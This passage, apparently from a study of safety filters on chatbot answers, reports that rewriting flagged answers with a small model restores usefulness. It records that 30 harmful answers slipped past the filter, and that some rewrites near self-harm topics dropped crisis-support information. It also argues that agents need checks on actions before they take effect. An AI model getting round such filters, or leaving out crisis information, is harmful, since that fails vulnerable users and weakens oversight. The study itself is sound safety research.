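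Rewriting the flagged answers recovered most of the lost usefulness, because most of those answers were harmless. In the last row of the table, a small language model rewrites each flagged answer, and the filter checks the new version once. Of the 120 flagged answers to handwritten prompts, 117 passed the filter after rewriting, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. Rewriting did not affect the 30 harmful answers that the filter did not flag. A separate review found that some rewritten answers on subjects close to self-harm left out information about crisis support.

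The study covered single chat exchanges, where an answer has no effect until someone reads it. An agent may send an email or delete a file before it writes an answer, so its operator has to check the request or each action before the action takes effect.
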